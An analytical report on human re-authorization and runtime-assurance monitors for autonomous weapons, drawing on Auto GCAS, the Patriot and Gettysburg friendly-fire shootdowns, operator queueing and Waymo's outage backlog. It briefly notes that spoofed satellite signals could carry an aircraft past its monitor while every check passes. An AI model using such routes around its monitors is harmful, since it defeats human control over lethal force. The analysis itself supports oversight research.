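To decide when an automatic recovery is needless, a 1995 study had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured how many seconds remained at each pull-up before it would have been too late to avoid the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that does not bother an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report this criterion but no rate of needless activations in service.

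Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and a formula determines whether the aircraft can still clear it. The image detector in the invented case has neither advantage and raises about 50 false alarms an hour. F-16 pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off, which helped them trust it. But an operator who switches off a re-authorization trigger disables the whole requirement, so a drafter should specify who may do that and for how long.

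### AI pilots and the aviation standard

The US Air Force is also testing aircraft with AI as the primary controller. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes an AI agent flying an F-16 while a human pilot supervises and can take control by flipping a switch. In August, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported that another modified F-16 had used infrared data to guide itself into position to intercept a T-38 jet. Because the safeguard D'Urso describes is a human pilot, these flights are better evidence for human takeover than for a verified backup. The program's manager says that the kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. This resembles Simplex because it is a step toward keeping faults in the AI away from the simpler systems underneath.

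ASTM F3269 is a published standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe the 2017 edition as the first such standard and say that it builds on Simplex. A 2021 edition allowed other kinds of filter. The standard covers designs in which one switch controls several recovery functions, such as avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones.

An aircraft can be about to break two limits at once. A system that always handles the more urgent danger first might cross a no-fly boundary while climbing over a hill. Hobbs and colleagues note that whether this is acceptable depends on the situation. For the ten aircraft, avoiding the hill should come first, provided the monitor locks the weapons before an aircraft leaves the box. A drafter could cite the standard for limits of this kind but would still have to set the order of priority.

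### Fallbacks from learned models

The backup controller can sometimes be complex. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which a neural network generates an escape path and a verified monitor simulates it. The monitor accepts the path only if it stays within every limit and ends in a state already known to be safe. If the network's next path fails the check, the aircraft follows the last path that passed.

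By the same logic, a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) could choose the fallback. It might detect that one holding area is over a busy road and suggest another. But the monitor would check only the limits someone had written down. When Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath, it never exceeded 7.7 mph, so a speed check would have passed the maneuver.

In a review, Or reaches a similar conclusion about robots controlled by foundation models. A barrier function can enforce a physical limit, but it can't determine whether the robot's picture of the world is right, whether the proposed action makes sense for the task, or whether local rules allow it. Or finds no single line of research that supplies all these checks. The review doesn't test any system, but the gap it describes is the one that matters for targeting.

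### Why no proof covers the choice of target

Sha's two examples show that a monitor must be able to confirm either that an answer is right, as with the sorted list, or that the system can recover if the answer is wrong, as with the steering command. A monitor can't confirm either one for an attack. No formula defines a lawful target the way "each item is no larger than the next" defines a sorted list. A strike also can't be undone, so a system has no good reason to accept a firing command whose correctness is unknown.

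Engineers can write a substitute formula, such as one that lets the weapon fire only if its software labels the object a tank with at least 95 percent confidence and detects no person within 100 m. With a monitor, they can prove that the weapon never fires unless the software reports that both conditions are met. The proof covers only the software's reports, so the weapon could still fire on a tracked excavator if the software labels it a tank with enough confidence and detects no one within 100 m.

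The monitor depends on reports for position too, but position can be defined without judgment, and engineers can measure it in several ways and put a bound on the error. Even perfect sensors would not settle whether an attack is lawful. The law of war prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Whether a house is still a military objective may depend on what the enemy intends to do with it. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems, and for targeting nobody has a specification to verify against.

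The commander's intention is slightly easier to check. If the commander approves a list of coordinates, a monitor can compare each aim point with it, just as it can enforce a list of hospitals that no missile may approach. This check proves that the missile is going where the commander sent it, but not that the list is correct. The commander in the invented case approved "armored vehicles," and only a person can say whether that was meant to include a vehicle with an ambulance parked against it.

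The argument is weaker for weapons that defend against missiles. An object closing on a warship at several times the speed of sound is probably a legitimate target, and sensors can measure its speed and course. A verified rule could therefore replace more of the human's work, as Phalanx's automatic mode already does. Even so, in 2003 a Patriot battery's screens showed a missile that did not exist, and a rule based on speed and course might well have approved an attack on it.

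### Who releases the weapon

A single design can combine runtime assurance with human re-authorization. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between unlatched systems, which return control to the primary controller as soon as the aircraft is back in a safe state, and latched systems, which wait for a separate release condition. One example they give is "having a human operator return control after assessing the problem." In a weapon, this condition amounts to re-authorization, because the computer halts the weapon and flies the fallback, and a person decides whether the attack may resume.

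A specification should therefore give a release condition for each trigger. For the invented case, it might look like this:

| Trigger | What the monitor can prove | Who releases the aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge of the box | The aircraft stays inside, if its position error is within a known bound | The monitor, once the aircraft has turned away |
| End of the hour | No strike lands late, if the missile's flight time is known | Nobody, because the authorization has ended |
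| Two strikes by one aircraft | The weapon stays locked after the second release | The commander, by raising the limit |
| Positions disagree | The weapon stays locked while they disagree | The operator, because both may be wrong |
| No contact for 60 seconds | The weapon locks on time | The operator, after confirming that the orders still apply |
| Three strikes in five minutes | All ten lock, if they can communicate | The operator, after reviewing the strikes |
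| Unfamiliar vehicle or changed label | The weapon locks when the software reports one | The operator, after viewing the images |
| Ambulance or apparently unarmed person | The weapon locks when the software reports one | The operator, after viewing the images |
| New rules of engagement | The weapon locks when the message arrives | The commander |

Automatic release is suitable only for events at the edge of the box, because a person has nothing left to judge once the aircraft is well inside again. This saves the operator some requests, but none of the 59 an hour in the earlier calculation, which all come from observations of possible targets. A verified backup therefore doesn't reduce the operator's work much, though it does make the wait safer.

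The monitor also needs interlocks, which are conditions under which a recovery maneuver must not start. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refueling. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a robot attached to another system, where a sudden maneuver could damage one or both. The drone boat that capsized its towboat in 2025 lacked such an interlock.

Runtime assurance adds parts that can fail and gives hackers more to attack, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would do the whole job. A weapon lock with a timer and a map of the box adds little complexity, but a monitor that also tries to judge targets would be almost as complex as the software it checks.

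### When the monitor's sensors are wrong

All the proofs above assume that the monitor knows the aircraft's state. If its position may be wrong by up to 100 m, the 305 m margin has to increase to 405 m. The general rule, from Or, is that the monitor should approve an action only if it satisfies every limit in every state the aircraft might be in.

This rule gives the aircraft a deadline when its navigation degrades. Suppose an aircraft loses satellite navigation while circling with its weapons locked, always at least 2 km from the edge of the box. Its motion sensors still track its position, but the possible error grows by 2 m every second. The monitor reserves 305 m for a turn, which leaves 1,695 m for error. After about 14 minutes, the monitor can no longer prove that the aircraft will stay inside the box. By then, the aircraft should already be flying home along a preset route.

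The rule fails if the real error is larger than the assumed one. An enemy can move the aircraft out of the box while every check passes by feeding it false satellite signals slowly enough to also mislead the motion sensors' corrections. In Or's example, a warehouse robot's out-of-date map shows a blocked aisle as clear. The planning model proposes a shortcut, and the low-level controller accepts the shortcut because it relies on the same map. A monitor should therefore have at least one source of information that the primary controller does not use. It also needs a way to recognize conditions its proof did not assume, because safety guarantees may not hold outside the defined operating conditions, as Hodge and colleagues warn. Out-of-distribution detectors can help, but they miss many such conditions.

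Auto GCAS checks its inputs for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and for values outside a reasonable range. It does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Staying passive is reasonable in this case because the pilot can still fly the aircraft.

An unmanned weapon needs a different rule, because if its monitor stopped intervening, nothing would prevent the targeting software from continuing to attack. The monitor should not start a maneuver that relies on a failed sensor, but it should still lock the weapons, which doesn't require knowing the aircraft's position. The safest arrangement is a lock that stays open only while it receives a regular signal from a healthy monitor. If the monitor crashes, loses power or detects a fault in itself, the signal stops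 and the lock closes.

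## Fitting a human decision into the time available

For most of the sample triggers, only a person may unlock a halted weapon. Re-authorization works only if that person's answer reaches the weapon in time to change what happens.

### The time budget

A drafter can check this with an inequality:

detection + transmission + understanding + decision + return of the command < T

T is the time from the anomalous event to the last moment when an answer can affect the outcome. Detection takes up the first part of T, from the event until the re-authorization trigger fires, and the rest is the time budget. Within that budget, the request and its images must reach the operator, the operator must understand the images and decide, and the answer must travel back and take effect.

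T is usually shorter than the time to impact, because an interceptor missile needs time to fly out and an attack drone needs room to turn away. The inequality also assumes that the operator is free. If the operator is busy with another request, the wait adds a sixth term, which can easily be the largest.

### A missile, a drone and a loitering aircraft

A sea-skimming missile flies so low that the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. With heights in meters, the radar can first see the missile at a distance of about

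4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) km

A radar 20 m above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 m from at most 27.6 km away, where the missile comes over the horizon. A missile flying at 290 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 95 seconds. At 850 m/s, it takes 32 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose the ship's interceptor averages 900 m/s and has to hit the missile at least 5 km away. The interceptor must leave the ship within about 72 seconds of the first sighting if the missile is slow, and within 21 seconds if it is fast.

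In the second case, a small attack drone is flying at 30 m/s toward a vehicle 600 m away, 20 seconds from impact, when its software's label for the vehicle changes. The drone needs about 3 seconds to turn away at 45 degrees of bank, so human re-authorization has to arrive within about 17 seconds.

The third case is the aircraft from the fuel example above, which can circle for 20 minutes.

The table gives plausible times for each step, in seconds. These are assumptions, and a real program would have to measure them.

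| Step | Slow missile | Fast missile | Attack drone | Loitering aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Transmission | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Understanding | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Decision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Return of the command | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 23 | 16 | 48 |
| T | 72 | 21 | 17 | 1,200 |

The officer's answer comes two seconds too late to stop the fast missile. The slow missile leaves time for a human decision, but not for many. If five slow missiles appear together and one officer spends 13 seconds on each, the fifth answer comes after 75 seconds. Keeping the system halted when no answer arrives is also the wrong rule for ship defense, because the ship may be lost. There is time for either re-authorization or a veto against a single slow missile, but a veto suits the task better.

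Naval crews already make decisions in seconds. The destroyer USS Carney spent months in the Red Sea shooting down weapons launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Its commander said the whole response to an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). The crew had to judge whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure nobody was on deck. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* also reports that destroyer crews often have only seconds to choose whether to engage and with what.

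These crews were on watch and expecting missiles, whereas an operator whose weapon has just halted must first find out why. The Red Sea record is good evidence that trained people can approve a defensive shot in under 20 seconds, but weak evidence that they could also deal with a halt during one. With a gun that opens fire at 2 km, an operator doesn't have time even to approve each target, since the slow missile covers that distance in 7 seconds and the fast one in 2.4.

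The attack drone has one second to spare, and only if its operator is already looking at the right screen. Designers can allow more time by having the drone break off at once and circle. With five minutes of spare battery, this raises the time available, T, from 17 seconds to 300. But the drone loses surprise, and the vehicle may leave. At 30 km/h, the vehicle would be 500 m away after a minute.

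For the loitering aircraft, the whole exchange takes 4 percent of the time its fuel allows. The target's movement usually sets the tighter limit, since the target may drive under trees or into a village long before the fuel runs low.

### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require a window of at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the window when a mission demanded it, but they would have to notify Congress. The rule would exclude defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay. It is partly meant to make human approval the default, so that anyone who wanted a weapon to attack without approval would have to give a reason.

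This rule is broader than re-authorization because it applies to every engagement, not only those that follow an anomaly. It is also less clear about what happens if the human doesn't respond. ARI writes of preserving some possibility of intervention, which suggests that the weapon attacks if five seconds pass without an objection. But ARI also describes the rule as turning fully autonomous functions into semi-autonomous ones, which suggests that the weapon waits for approval. A statute would have to specify whether the human gets a short window to veto each attack or must approve every target.

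A re-authorization rule could use the five seconds as a minimum. The control station would reject any "yes" that the operator gave less than five seconds after the images appeared. This would prevent reflex approvals and take up very little of the time available to an aircraft that can circle for 20 minutes.

### Where the five seconds come from

ARI bases the number on research into how quickly people grasp a changing scene. It says that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, that their awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds, and that extra time helps less after that. It cites a Canadian report on combat identification and a Dutch study of drivers, and the Dutch study supports a window longer than five seconds.

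Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, studied how much warning the driver of an automated car needs before taking over. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked each one as slower than, faster than or level with their own. No clip lasted five seconds, so the study did not directly test ARI's five-second figure. How long accuracy kept improving depended on what participants had to judge.

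| Judgment | Viewing time after which more brought no significant gain |
| --- | --- |
| Which lane each car was in | 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | 7 seconds |
| Where the cars were | 12 seconds |
| Their relative speeds | None found, up to 20 seconds |

ARI's seven seconds is therefore long enough to count cars but too short to judge their relative speeds, which Lu and colleagues conclude takes 20 seconds or more. An operator deciding about an ambulance near a tank has to make that kind of judgment, since it matters whether the ambulance is leaving or arriving.

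The three-second minimum has weaker support. Accuracy improved between one and three seconds, but the study did not identify a point below which awareness is useless. In an earlier pilot, seven people watched traffic clips and pressed a key when they would have felt safe taking over. The shortest time was three seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough.

Other driving experiments that Lu and colleagues review are more favorable to the proposal. In one, few drivers given two seconds' warning got through a hazardous situation safely, but drivers given five or eight seconds did considerably better. In another, drivers needed at least eight seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they had been driving all along. The second result matters more here because a hidden hazard is closer to what the operator of a halted weapon is looking for.

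Lu and colleagues decline to recommend a general warning time, because the time people need depends heavily on the complexity of the scene. They also warn that their figures may be too low. Their participants, recruited at an engineering university, were alert, knew the task in advance and had no decision to make. In a follow-up, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain awareness.

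Individuals also differ widely in how quickly they respond. In driving tests by Eriksson and Stanton, described by EE World, people took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing urgent was happening. A drafter should therefore plan for slow operators instead of average ones. Asking operators how long they need would not settle how much time to allow, because participants in the 2017 study who felt short of time did not reliably perform worse.

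Drivers watching traffic are an imperfect model for an operator studying a still image of a vehicle, who may need less time to find objects and more to judge what they are. But nothing in the study suggests that five seconds is enough for a difficult decision. ARI similarly describes its number as the lower bound of the range in which human judgment is possible, and adds that operators also need training and well-designed screens.

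### Ten seconds or less

ARI considers the distinction between automatic and manual modes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as it says the 2003 Patriot shootdowns did, because the operator cannot absorb a recommendation and override it in time. This is also hard to reconcile with its proposed five-second window, which is half as long.

The two claims are compatible only if they refer to different periods. The ten seconds cover the whole engagement, including detection and the interceptor's flight, while the five seconds cover only the operator's part. If the machinery uses six of the ten seconds, the operator gets four, just under ARI's floor. On this reading, the floor would rule out ten-second engagements unless they were exempt, but it would permit an 11-second engagement, which would give the operator only one more second.

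The statement about the two modes is also too strong, because even when the operator has no time to think, the weapon fires by default in automatic mode but not in manual mode. If the aircraft on the screen is friendly, that difference decides whether its pilot lives. At ten seconds, the operator loses most of the ability to improve on the default, so for very short engagements the choice of default matters more than the length of the window. The exception is a well-prepared crew with a simple question to answer, as on the Carney, where the shortest engagements took nine seconds.

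### When requests pile up

So far each operator has had one request at a time. In the invented case, the detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate produces 59 halts an hour. If the operator spends 45 seconds on each, the work fills 59 × 45 / 3,600, or 74 percent of the hour. Some requests still have to wait, because they arrive at uneven intervals and the operator is sometimes busy with an earlier one.

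The standard model is a single-server queue, with requests arriving at random and taking varying times to answer. If S is the mean time per request and ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy, the mean delay from request to answer is

S / (1 − ρ) = 45 / (1 − 0.7375) ≈ 171 seconds

So an answer that takes 45 seconds of work arrives after almost three minutes on average, and 35 percent of answers take more than three minutes. By then the image that prompted the request is badly out of date.

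The delay rises steeply as the operator gets busier. The table applies the same formula to the detector settings considered earlier.

| False-alarm rate | Halts per hour | Operator busy | Mean delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 109 | Over 100% | Keeps growing |
| 5% | 59 | 74% | 171 seconds |
| 1% | 18 | 23% | 58 seconds |
| 0.1% | 7 | 9% | 49 seconds |

At 10 percent, the operator can answer only 80 of the 109 requests an hour, and the backlog grows until most of the aircraft are waiting. A drafter who sets the detector's threshold therefore also sets the operator's response time.

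The formula is somewhat pessimistic for a group of only ten aircraft because it assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many aircraft are already waiting. A halted aircraft that only tracks one vehicle makes no new requests, so requests fall as more aircraft wait, but only because those aircraft are doing less of their job. Allowing for this, the ten aircraft would halt about 51 times an hour and wait about 95 seconds each time.

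Averages don't show how long aircraft wait when many requests arrive at once. If jamming halts all ten aircraft together, one operator receives ten requests when the link returns. At 45 seconds each, the last aircraft gets its answer after seven and a half minutes, an eighth of the authorized hour.

How bad this is depends on what the operator has to decide. If the only question is whether the commander's orders still apply after the interruption, one answer can cover all ten aircraft. But if each aircraft has a different unfamiliar vehicle in view, the operator has to look at ten sets of images. The screen should therefore group requests that have the same cause and first show those that will lose their value soonest.

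### The San Francisco power cut

A queue of this kind formed on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes to ask a person for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests," which created a backlog. The resulting delays contributed to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

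The cars behaved much as a halted weapon should. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo explained that they wait until a remote agent handles the request, which usually happens promptly. It counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. That is almost twice the number of cars in the area, so some cars probably stopped more than once, although some accounts give the figure as the number of stalled cars.

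The likely bottleneck was the number of human agents, not transmission. In a February 2026 letter published by Senator Ed Markey's office (2026), Waymo gave the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 to those abroad. Answers normally arrived within "a matter of seconds." But only about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That ratio works when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but the power cut caused hundreds of them to need help on the same evening.

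The backlog also blocked other ways of reaching a person. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. At a regulator's conference in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

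Waymo responded by improving its staffing for major incidents and creating a system to rank problems by urgency, but it would not tell the city how many people it had added. It also reduced how often its cars request confirmation. It had introduced these requests out of caution when its service was small. It now sends the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively."

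That is a sensible fix for a taxi at a dark traffic light, where the right action is known and a human adds little. It would be dangerous for weapons, because if the ten aircraft stopped requesting re-authorization whenever many of them needed it, the safeguard would disappear in the conditions the commander had not expected. Waymo's experience also suggests that the requirement should limit the worst-case response time, since a three-minute limit on the average would have looked adequate there until the lights went out. The rule could, for example, require the last answer within three minutes when every aircraft halts at once. In the invented case, one operator could then spend no more than 18 seconds on each aircraft.

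### The military case for speed

The main military objection is that a side that waits loses. ARI, which wants a mandatory delay, states the objection fairly. A force that can observe, decide and act faster than its enemy has a structural advantage, and autonomous weapons extend that advantage beyond what a purely human command can match. If only one side's drones pause for permission, that side will lose drones and miss targets.

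People who want more human control also worry about this gap in speed. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

The harm from a delay depends on what happens during it. A delay of a few seconds can lead to the loss of the ship facing a fast missile. For the ten aircraft, suppose that a vehicle in the open finds cover after ten minutes on average, and is equally likely to do so at any moment. A delay of 171 seconds would then let 25 percent of the vehicles escape, a delay of 52 seconds about 8 percent, and ARI's five seconds less than 1 percent. These losses apply only to the observations that cause a halt, which are 59 out of 1,000 at the 5 percent setting. The objection is therefore fairly weak for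 loitering attacks on vehicles, unless the aircraft have to circle within range of air defenses.

The simplest way to further reduce the burden of re-authorization is to exempt defense against incoming weapons, as ARI proposes. The exemption should apply only when the target is itself a weapon in flight, such as a missile or shell, because a military can describe almost anything it owns as defensive. An aircraft hunting for the launcher that fired a missile usually has minutes for a human decision, so it does not need the exemption.

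Commanders can also authorize contingencies in advance, like the vetted actions that Bell would allow after a lost link. In the hypothetical case, the commander could decide before launch that, if the link fails, the aircraft may keep attacking for ten minutes inside a 2 km square that surveillance has shown to be free of civilians. Jamming would then cause no delay. But approving unfamiliar vehicles in advance would not be useful, because it would remove them as a trigger for re-authorization.

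If a second operator shares the 59 requests an hour, the mean delay in the simple model falls from 171 seconds to 52, because both operators are seldom busy when a new request arrives. If all ten aircraft halt at once, the last answer comes after 225 seconds instead of 450. Militaries buy autonomous weapons partly to need fewer people, so they may resist adding a second operator. A reserve operator who normally does other work would be cheaper, but would have to follow the mission closely enough to step in without a briefing.

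The remaining option is to slow only the attack, as an aircraft does when it locks its weapons and keeps tracking. In the 2016 report that ARI quotes, Scharre thought that many weapons could keep a person in charge of authorizing targets "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay." While it waits, the aircraft can move into a firing position and take better images, so that an approval takes effect within seconds. It would have spent some of the 45 seconds on the approach anyway. This saves the least time when the aircraft is already in position and the target is about to disappear, which is also when the operator will feel the most pressure to approve without looking closely.

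## Keeping human approval from becoming automatic

Suppose the operator of the ten aircraft approves all 59 requests in the hour. The log would show a human decision after every halt, but the safeguard would only have delayed the aircraft. They would continue after all ten anomalies, because the detector missed 0.5 of them and the operator approved the other 9.5.

A more careful operator might refuse 80 percent of the genuine anomalies and wrongly refuse 10 percent of the false alarms. The hour would then go like this:

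- 9.5 × 0.2 = 1.9 bad engagements approved
- 0.5 anomalies missed by the detector, so 2.4 of the ten continue
- 49.5 × 0.1 = about 5 needless refusals

A supervisor who scored these two operators by accuracy and speed could easily prefer the one who always approves. The careful operator answers 52 of the 59 requests correctly, or 88 percent. The one who always approves is right 84 percent of the time, because most halts are false alarms, and also clears the queue faster. A requirement should therefore set separate limits for bad approvals and needless refusals.

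### Why operators stop refusing

About five in six halts are false alarms, so an operator who re-authorizes the weapon is usually right and learns to do it sooner. Hospital staff call this problem alarm fatigue. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the warnings. Many of those overrides were sensible, so doctors got into the habit of overriding.

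Automation bias also makes operators more likely to approve a request. In a 2004 review of decision aids for time-critical work, the engineer Mary Cummings described how people who receive a computer's answer tend not to look for evidence against it, especially when short of time. A re-authorization request contains two outputs from the machine, an alarm and a label such as "tank, 94 percent." Alarm fatigue leads the operator to discount the alarm, while automation bias makes the label persuasive.

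The queue also pressures operators to decide quickly, since every minute spent on one request keeps other aircraft waiting. If the screen shows only the aircraft's own image and label, even a diligent operator has little to check them against.

Fear of blame can also push operators toward approval. If an operator refuses and a tank escapes, the commander knows at once whose decision it was, but if the operator approves within the rules and the target turns out to be wrong, investigators may well conclude that the operator acted reasonably. The 2003 Patriot shootdowns illustrate most of these pressures.

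### The Tornado

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Patriot's engineers borrowed the mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, where mistaken identity is more likely, and early guidance was against using automatic mode. Crews used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control, and the Army trusted it after the war. Hawley warned about the consequences in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the investigators said that Hawley had predicted everything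 that happened.

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

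The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists what went wrong. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's computer used a definition of an anti-radiation missile that covered weapons from around the world and was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wide view of surrounding air traffic.

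The crew had about one minute to decide (FlightGlobal reports less than a minute). That is much longer than the ten seconds or less that ARI gives for the 2003 shootdowns, and it weakens the argument that no human could have helped. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms.

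*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense," within the rules. That seems fair to the crew. It also shows the pressure on them to fire, since wrongly holding fire could have killed them and wrongly firing within the rules brought no finding against them.

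The battery also faced an extreme version of the base-rate problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. It called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. But it found the largely automatic operating procedure poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator control. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, two of 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

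### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. They left it in automatic mode but had the batteries switch their launchers to standby. This in effect required human authorization, because nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

The safeguard failed the first time it was needed, when a battery shot down the US Navy F/A-18. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker searched for the supposed missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

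An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that, in the end, a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. This rule replaced a form of approval that was too easy to give by accident. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for commanders to get specific approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, there were no more missiles to intercept.

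### One approval, one effect

The director's order both prepared the launchers and permitted them to fire, but the director had only meant to prepare them. More time or a better picture of the sky might have shown that the track was false, but neither would have corrected the director's misunderstanding of the order.

A US aircraft carrier had a similar accident in 1992. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes how officers on the USS Saratoga started a simulated attack on ships about three miles away during a NATO exercise. They had sailors woken to operate the missiles but did not make sure that everyone knew it was a drill. When an operator asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles, the officers granted it without understanding the term, which to the operators meant a real attack. One operator asked whether this was the real thing, and a colleague said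 yes without checking with the officers. Two missiles hit the Turkish ship Muavenet, killing five people and seriously injuring 13.

The Navy's court of inquiry recommended standard terms, separate checklists for drills and real firings, and repeating orders back. But repeating the words alone would not have helped the Patriot crews, because "Launchers to ready" would have sounded right to everyone. The person receiving an order should state its effect: "If I do that, the battery will fire."

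For the ten aircraft, a drafter could require three separate commands:

1. "Attack this vehicle" applies to one aircraft and one target, and expires.
2. "Ignore this vehicle and search" unlocks nothing until the aircraft finds a different target and no trigger applies.
3. "Stay halted" keeps the weapons locked.

None of these should change the aircraft's mode or clear a trigger on another aircraft. If the operator gives one answer for all ten aircraft after jamming, that answer should only let the aircraft resume searching. The confirmation screen should describe the consequence of confirming, for example "Aircraft 4 will fire at this vehicle in about 40 seconds," because an operator can know which button to press without knowing what the aircraft will do next.

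### The USS Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea after an attack by Houthi drones and missiles. The cruiser's captain decided to fire at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier, which the crew had misidentified as anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile reached them. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

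The Navy published its investigation a year later. The two main ways for the ship and aircraft to recognize each other had both been unreliable. Link 16, the data network that shares positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser also believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know the IFF system was not working.

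An experienced officer made this decision, and the investigators called it "neither reasonable nor prudent." Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they also criticized the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy relieved the captain about a month after the shootdown, so approving an attack does not always protect the person who approves it. But the prospect of blame weeks later probably influences a decision less than the fear that a missile will hit in seconds.

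Investigators found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not speak up, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the failure to too little training together and a lack of "forceful backup," the Navy's term for stepping in when a colleague is making a mistake. The cruiser had operated with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

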